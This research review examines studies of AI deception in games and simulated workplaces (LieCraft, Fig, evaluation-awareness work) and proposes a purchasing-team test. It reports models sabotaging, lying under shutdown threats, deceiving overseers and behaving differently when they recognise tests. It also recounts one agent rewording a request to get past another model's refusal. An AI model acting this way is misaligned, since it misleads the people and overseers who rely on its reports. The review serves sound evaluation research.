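1. Every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors learn what everyone chose, while cooperators learn nothing.
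2. The players pass round a hand of cards and each secretly plays one. Some cards help the mission and others sabotage it. The game then reveals the five cards in random order.
3. The players discuss the cards and vote on whether to continue, for up to five rounds.
4. The cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote.

A sabotage card doesn't prove that anyone defected, because players sometimes have nothing better to play. Five cooperators who play as well as possible still have about a 9 per cent chance of playing three such cards in a mission.

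Cooperators earn points for helpful cards and correct accusations, and lose points for false accusations. Defectors get a bonus at the start and another if their sabotage succeeds and the cooperators don't catch them. Olson and colleagues searched for reward values that would rule out dull strategies, such as always cooperating and never accusing anyone.

Neither side is always the better choice, but the two are not equal on average. The search kept only rewards that gave a lone defector an expected lead of 3 to 10 points, as compensation for the risk. In the paper's example, a correct accusation earns 5 points, a false one costs 5, and the sabotage bonus is 5. The accusation rewards cancel out on average, and the defector escapes about 70 per cent of the time, so its expected lead is

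0.6966 × 5 ≈ 3.5 points,

plus the starting bonus. A player that cared only about its average score would therefore defect, and one that cooperates may be avoiding the risk rather than the dishonesty.

The table shows how often each of the 12 models chose to defect. The average covers all ten settings.

| Model (% of choices to defect) | Average | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
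| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11 | 16 | 33 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 29 | 10 | 1 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 57 | 61 | 3 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22 | 88 | 17 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 24 | 20 | 58 | 3 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 43 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
| Gemma3-12B | 27 | 8 | 69 | 24 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28 | 46 | 34 | 20 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31 | 43 | 52 | 11 | 40 |
| Gemma3-27B | 47 | 15 | 85 | 0 | 88 |
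| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 87 | 87 | 77 | 84 |
| Mean of the 12 models | 28 | 40 | 46 | 14 | 42 |

The setting made a large difference for most models, even though the rules were the same. Qwen2.5 defected in 88 per cent of fantasy missions but only 5 per cent of insurance missions. This supports the worry that models treat an obvious game as a place where ordinary morality doesn't apply. But the pattern isn't general, because finance had the highest average defection rate and both Gemma models defected far more in finance than in fantasy. In the criminal setting, cooperating helps with a crime, so defecting may be the more ethical choice.

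Defectors outscored the cooperators in roughly 20 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most accurate accuser, and models that accused well generally also deceived well. These comparisons are less reliable than the choices in the table because the models decided when to play each side. If Claude made the same number of choices in each setting, over nine-tenths of its defections were in the fantasy and criminal settings. The setting may also have affected skill, but in their main results Olson and colleagues break down only the choice of side by setting.

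LieCraft's players choose their own side, but the game explicitly offers them sabotage as an option, which an office job doesn't.

### Games altered to order

LieCraft changes the story and leaves the game alone. Fig, the system with the catalogue of 135 games, alters the game itself in five steps:

1. A language model turns a researcher's description of a behaviour into a definition, up to 15 more specific behaviours and a scoring guide.
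2. Another prompt selects suitable games from the catalogue, and a model can also invent new ones.
3. A designer model proposes changes to the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions. It must leave the player a workable alternative to the behaviour.
4. A coding agent builds the altered game and two scripted players, only one of which shows the behaviour. Fig rejects the game if both scripts lead to the same actions or results.
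5. The tested model plays, and Fig scores whether it attempted the behaviour, carried it out and succeeded.

In one trading game, Fig changed the partner to sell a player's preferred resource at a discount if the player first made costly trades suggesting it wanted something else. Deception attempts rose from 0 to 5 in 14 games.

Fig scores behaviour using both a program that checks the state of the game, for instance whether a bid exceeded the player's budget, and a language model that judges the transcript. If the program detects the behaviour, Fig counts it as present. Otherwise, Fig uses the model's judgement. The program can therefore correct the model when it misses deception, but not when it reports deception that didn't occur.

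Gu and colleagues tested five models three times each on 204 altered games. For 60 of these, they also had a control version.

| Behaviour | Attempt rate (%) | Change from control, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6 | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Deception | 54.8 | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal | 49.7 | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1 | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
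| Exploiting a loophole | 30.3 | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3 | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Average | 45.2 | +10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The average increase of 10.9 points is good evidence that Fig can bring out behaviour in general. For deception, the interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the changes made models more deceptive. The controls also differ from the altered versions in more than one respect, so the increase can't be attributed to any single change. In an auction game, for example, the altered version had a loophole, a description of it for the player and a scripted opponent, while the control had none of these.

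Fig chose and altered the games to encourage deception, and the prompt told players to win, so the 54.8 per cent figure does not estimate how often models deceive in ordinary games. When a different prompt urged players to look for strategies and hidden mechanics as well, deception attempts rose by 9.2 points. Gu and colleagues left Claude out because it refused to play some scenarios, which probably made the average higher than if they had counted refusals as honest play.

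Fig's most useful idea for realistic tests may be its hybrid opponents, which follow a script only when a particular event occurs and otherwise let a language model decide what to do. Fully scripted opponents are easy to control but often behave strangely. Human reviewers judged 96.7 per cent of hybrid opponents realistic, compared with 43.3 per cent of scripted ones.

The evidence for that improvement is limited. The scripted opponents came from 30 games and the hybrids from only six, so differences between the games may explain part of the improvement. The first two reviewers agreed on 48 per cent of the scripted cases and 64 per cent of the hybrid ones, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Hybrids can also contradict themselves. In one game, the language model announced that cooperation had to end, but the script later made the promised concession. A trading game would still be unlike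 a job even with a convincing opponent.

### Whether agents recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews several signs of this from 2025. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of remarks about being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

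Researchers can also show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it to tell them apart. The usual score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Li and colleagues found scores of 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models, with the newest model from each major company doing best. The models may be partly recognizing style rather than tests, because every model judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use.

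If models answer honestly, these scores are probably an upper limit on what they notice when nobody asks. Counting only spontaneous remarks gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activations in six models differed between test prompts and real ones.

It is less clear how much recognising a test affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns against equating recognition with changed behaviour. According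 to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

We can't be sure whether recognising a test makes a model behave better, because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Casey and colleagues expect recognition to reduce covert behaviour, which would make their measured rates too low, but they accept that a model may care less about the consequences of deception in a game. An office setting doesn't remove the problem, since agents in *Trilemma* often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation.

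Comparisons between test conditions are more robust than estimates of how often models lie. Suppose models would lie in 20 per cent of cases when lying helps them and 10 per cent when it doesn't, and recognising the test halves both figures. The experimenter would observe 10 and 5 per cent, underestimating both rates but still finding that incentives matter. This works only if both versions of the test look equally artificial and recognition affects behaviour similarly in each.

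### A test for a purchasing team

A test with a small purchasing team could show whether agents that share one payoff mislead each other at work. Two agents, the scouts, each investigate one supplier, and a third agent, the buyer, places a single order. The buyer sees both suppliers' catalogues, in which they promise to deliver on time. One supplier, North, charges 50, and the other, South, charges 40. In half of the runs, the scout investigating South finds a record that only it can see, showing that South will deliver late.

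An order is worth 100 to the team if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late. The team's result T is therefore 50 if the buyer chooses North and −40 if it chooses South when South is late. The buyer always receives T. Each scout receives

α × C + (1 − α) × T,

where C is 60 if the buyer chooses the scout's own supplier and 0 otherwise. At α = 0, all three agents have the same payoff. Changing α changes the incentives but leaves the task as it was.

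| α | South's scout warns the buyer | South's scout conceals the delay | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −40 | Warning |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | Warning |
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 | Concealing |

Concealment becomes more rewarding than honesty at α = 0.6. The middle version, at α = 0.5, is useful because the agents' interests differ but honesty is still the better choice. If concealment became common there, the mention of private rewards would be a more likely cause than a calculation of which choice earns more.

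The prompts would use ordinary business language, and the agents would work with real purchasing software. The prompts would describe α as the share of a scout's evaluation that depends on its own supplier, without mentioning points, players or deception. Scouts could write to the buyer or stay silent. After delivery, the buyer would report to a manager, played by a program, who would know only what the buyer reported about the order. In half the runs, every agent would lose 5 if the manager heard that the order was late.

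| Feature | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same model and wording, with only α changed | Differences caused by roles or by words such as "rival" |
| One payoff for everyone at α = 0 | Hidden competition, like the gold ranking in Shi's settlement |
| Optional messages | False statements that occur only because an agent had to say something |
| A log of everything each agent has read, including messages | Counting a relayed report as an invention |
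| A separate copy of the scout, asked whether South will be late | Most cases in which the scout misread the record |
| A rerun with the warning added | Counting silence as deception when it made no difference to the buyer |
| Runs in which South delivers on time | Mistaking a habit of warning, or of saying nothing, for a response to the facts |
| Separate scoring of reports to the manager | Confusing a team that deceives its overseer with teammates who deceive each other |

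The log matters because a transcript may not show what an agent believes about its partner. *Mind or Message* (2026) found that negotiating agents tracked the conversation much better than the hidden facts it was supposed to reveal. The separate copy answers its question outside the run, so the question can't prompt the scout to mention the delay. The rerun applies Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's functional test, with the buyer as the target.

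These checks still wouldn't establish intent in every case. A scout might understand the record but forget to mention it. If forgetting is the cause, concealment should be about equally common at every α. The scout might also recognize that it is being tested, so a separate copy of the model should rate how much each version looks like a test. If the ratings differ between versions, the comparison is less trustworthy.

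The experiment can be small. If scouts concealed the delay in 5 per cent of cases at α = 0 and 15 per cent at α = 0.8, about 140 late deliveries per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Finding no concealment in 140 independent cases at α = 0 would also be worth publishing, because the true rate in this task would then probably be below about 2 per cent.

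## From games to AI-to-AI interaction: the argument examined

People who cite the game studies as a warning about agents at work rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. AI models deceive other agents in games.
2. They do so because of a general disposition or because they respond to incentives, not because they are playing a game.
3. Agents at work will meet similar incentives.
4. So agents at work will deceive one another.

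Premise 2 combines two explanations. One is that models have a general disposition to say false things. In that case they will do so at work whatever the payoffs, and the argument does not need premise 3. Shi's settlement agents fit this explanation, because they misreported in 28.65 per cent of their messages despite a shared goal. The other is that models respond to incentives, in which case the conclusion depends on what deployed agents stand to gain. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 invented to bargain with suppliers fit this explanation.

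Premise 1 is true, but it covers deception ranging from Pluribus's bluffs in poker to lies told in Werewolf, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gave models a made-up history of six rounds in a game between two teams, ending in a confrontation where lying would benefit the model. All 38 models lied at least once. That result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that lies in 5 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of lying at least once in 50.

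### Whether the game causes the lies

Olson and colleagues, who designed LieCraft, see two problems with premise 2. One is the "magic circle", a game-studies term for a space with its own rules, where players set aside ordinary social obligations. A poker player's bluff is weak evidence of how that player treats colleagues, and a model that recognises it is in a game may likewise apply the norms of games. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, makes a similar comparison with actors, since someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle off stage.

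How a game is described affects what models do, as LieCraft's ten settings showed, but a business setting doesn't always improve behaviour. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares prompts that keep the payoffs of four social dilemmas but describe them either as business or as sharing between friends. Across three models, cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher with the friends description. This estimate comes from reconstructed published rates rather than new runs, and it measures cooperation, not honesty. It is still relevant because agents at work will mostly be given business descriptions.

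How much a game's context matters also depends on the model. According to *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), context affected GPT-3.5 much more than the game's structure did. *Framing the Game* (2025) reports that, in the same line of research, GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the structure.

A game alone is not enough to make a model lie, since changing the stakes within one game changes how often some models deceive. *Lying to Win* (2026) kept the rules the same and varied what the prompt put at stake. None of the three models deceived when there was no threat. Under a threat of shutdown, the deception rate was 26.72 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent for Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4o still never deceived. In Taylor and Bergen's experiment, 11 of 18 models sent more false messages when points were at stake. A shutdown threat is an imperfect test of incentives, though,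 because machines that fight for survival are common in fiction, and the models may have been imitating those stories.

The actor comparison also weakens the critics' argument, because a deployed agent is given a role too, such as buyer for a firm that wants the lowest price. In *Evolving Deception*, Kimi generated text that justified misleading a counterpart as "bluffing", so a model may apply the norms of games to commerce. It may also misclassify real use as a game. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected AI transcripts that people had posted on the social network X. In several, a model wrongly treated an ordinary conversation as a test or a role-play and adjusted its answers.

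Olson and colleagues also worry about memorisation. Strategy guides for games such as Avalon and Diplomacy are online, so a model may be repeating published tactics. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested for memorisation in simpler games, including tic-tac-toe and Nim, by rewording the rules without changing the possible sequences of moves. Each model played 100 games per wording, and the quality of play hardly changed. But the summaries of the models' reasoning frequently named the original game, and a model can recognise a game without naming it, so new wording doesn't rule out memorised play. The same doubt applies to *The Secret Agenda*, where renaming the teams Snails and Slugs did not stop the lying.

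*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about what to do. In its Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, models faced situations that no published tournament could have contained, and they played very differently from one another although they had presumably learned from the same literature. The differences in play are weak evidence, because two models can take different lessons from the same texts.

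For the transfer argument, the source of a tactic matters less than what triggers it. Training data presumably include advice on haggling as well as guides to Avalon. An agent could learn from such advice to tell a supplier, falsely, that a rival had quoted less, and the supplier would still be misled. Memorisation prevents transfer only if the game itself triggers the model's recall of the tactic. Memorisation is a more serious problem for claims about skill, since a model that deceives well with a published script may do badly without one.

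Another objection is that tests can encourage the deception they are meant to measure. Summerfield and colleagues draw a parallel with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, who ran one of these projects, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee and found that its trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. In an AI test, the prompt may leave no honest way to reach a goal, as in the bidding example from *Evolving Deception*, or suggest withholding information, as Shi's planning template did.

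Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions, which KnownLieBench and DecepEval both have. A control shows how much deception the pressure adds. Real clients do sometimes make impossible demands, but a control can't show how often deployed agents come under that pressure.

Premise 2 is partly right, because incentives affect deception both in games and in simulated business. But the setting changes the rates so much that a percentage measured in Werewolf is not a reliable estimate for a purchasing department.

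### Whether agents at work face similar incentives

Fauchard and colleagues defend hidden-role games as stand-ins for auction markets and climate agreements, where the parties also have private information and partly conflicting interests. They add that real groups of agents are unlikely to be purely cooperative. Procurement and bargaining also fit this description, and some games are fair proxies for them. In a bidding game, as in procurement, each supplier knows its own costs but the client doesn't. The game Diplomacy resembles negotiations where nobody can enforce a promise. Werewolf is a worse proxy because a werewolf who reveals its role will lose, while a supplier can win a contract honestly.

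Hidden information and conflict don't always give an agent a reason to mislead, however. Suppose an agent values a licence at 100 in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the best rival bids 90, an honest bid of 100 wins the licence for 90. A bid of 95 has the same result, and a bid of 85 loses the licence. If the rival bids 110, a bid of 120 wins, but the agent pays 10 more than the licence is worth to it. The agent can never gain by misstating its value. If the winner had to pay its own bid instead, the agent would do better to bid below 100, even though the hidden information and the conflict would be the same.

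Penalties can also make lying unprofitable. If a supplier would gain $10,000 from a false delivery promise but faces a $50,000 penalty, it loses money on average when the client enforces the penalty more than one time in five. Most games leave out such penalties, so "similar incentives" should mean that both the gains and the penalties for lying are similar.

The incentives that deployed agents face are hard to determine. Shi observes that real deployments rarely include a payoff matrix or a formal procedure for announcements. A deployed agent typically has a business objective written in ordinary prose, along with whatever habits its training produced. Adding a matrix to a test creates another problem. *Framing the Game* points out that it signals to the model that the task is a game.

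*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count. It used GPT-5.1 to sort 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of these to three games on average. It then generated a scenario for each match, and 1,535 scenarios passed a quality check.

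| Game | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 |
| Chicken | 379 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 |
| Coordination | 180 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 |
| No Conflict | 28 |

None of these games is zero-sum, although much of the evidence on deception comes from zero-sum games. But the table doesn't show how often agents will face each game. It lists risks, so it omits the work that goes smoothly, where shared goals are probably most common. If one risk fits three games, we can't determine the parties' payoffs from its description. Cobben and colleagues also included only symmetric games, in which both sides have the same position. That excludes cases where a seller knows about a defect and the buyer doesn't, which gives the seller an obvious opportunity to deceive.

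Models with identical incentives can behave very differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for the two parties together 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. These figures measure cooperation rather than honesty, but they show why the step from premise 3 to the conclusion needs evidence about each model.

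Premise 3 is plausible for agents from different companies that deal with each other once and can't check each other's claims. It is much less plausible for a team of agents within one company, unless the company scores each agent separately. Nobody seems to have published figures on how common either arrangement is.

### Errors in both directions

Pooling the published results would overstate deception in one respect, because many of them come from games where the role requires it. In other respects, the published rates are too low. A count of deceptive messages misses the planned silence in the competitive version of Shi's settlement. A researcher who saw only the public messages would also miss much of the deception, since 43.7 per cent of the competitive agents' private messages were scored as deceptive, compared with 16.3 per cent of their public ones. A study of lies between teammates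 could miss collusion entirely, because it wouldn't record the traders' deception of their manager.

One way to correct an unbalanced record is to reweight it, as pollsters do when too many of their respondents are old. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | Conversations studied | Deceptive | Rate | Share of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 700 | 420 | 60% | 5% |
| Mixed-motive | 250 | 75 | 30% | 35% |
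| Cooperative | 50 | 2 | 4% | 60% |

The pooled rate is 497 out of 1,000, or 49.7 per cent. Weighting each setting by its share of actual use gives

0.05 × 60 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.60 × 4 = 15.9 per cent.

The agents behave the same way in both calculations, but the rate is two-thirds lower in the second because researchers in this example mostly studied a setting that is rare in practice.

Suppose nobody had studied the cooperative setting. The other two settings would contribute 13.5 points to the overall figure, and the cooperative setting would contribute 0.6 times an unknown rate. The overall figure could then be anywhere from 13.5 to 73.5 per cent, and no choice of weights could narrow that range. Even a small study would narrow it considerably. If 2 out of 50 conversations were deceptive, the 95 per cent interval for the cooperative rate would run from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, which would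 put the overall figure between roughly 14 and 22 per cent if the other rates are exact.

Reweighting also assumes that the rate measured in each setting would hold in use. If the 60 per cent comes from agents playing werewolves, it is weak evidence about rival trading agents that nobody told to lie. The categories may also be too broad. GPT-5.2 broke between 15 and 97 per cent of its announcements across six games, all of which would fall in the mixed-motive row.

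### Possible, responsive to incentives, or frequent

"Agents will deceive one another" can mean that they sometimes do, that they do it more when they benefit from it, or that they do it often. Each claim needs a different kind of study.

A single authentic case is enough to show that deception is possible, even if other reported cases are fake. In one of the transcripts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the coding agent Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then rewrote the request to present the transcript as an aid for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call cases like this "real-world proofs of existence". Their evidence is mostly screenshots, which people can fake. A language model scored each report out of 9 for how convincing and serious it was, and 516 of the 698 incidents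 that passed received the lowest passing score of 5.

To show that deception responds to incentives, researchers need a comparison in which only the incentive changes. Taylor and Bergen's experiment and KnownLieBench both use one. LieCraft includes a related check on whether models choose to join the deceiving side. When Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, which leaves the relative appeal of the two sides unchanged, most of the open models they tested changed their choices little. Some reacted more when only the reward for catching a defector increased. A comparison like this supports a claim about direction, such as that agents lie more when lying is rewarded, but the size of the effect may be quite different with another model or prompt.

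Measuring how often agents deceive each other in use requires a representative sample with a known denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found their 698 incidents among 3.4 million posts. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319 between October 2025 and March 2026, a factor of 4.9, while the wider set of posts that seemed to report scheming grew by a factor of 1.7. The rise in incidents could mean that agents misbehaved more, that more people used agents, or that users posted better evidence. The figures cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many conversations took place. Users also post only what they notice, and they seldom read what one agent writes to another.

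A company could measure the rate of deception by randomly sampling exchanges between agents from its logs and checking the agents' claims against its records. If about 1 per cent of exchanges contained a deceptive claim, it would need about 9,500 independent exchanges to estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The sample would have to include occasions when an agent had relevant information but sent nothing. The company would also have to record what each agent stood to gain, because otherwise nobody could reweight the result for a business with a different mix of work.
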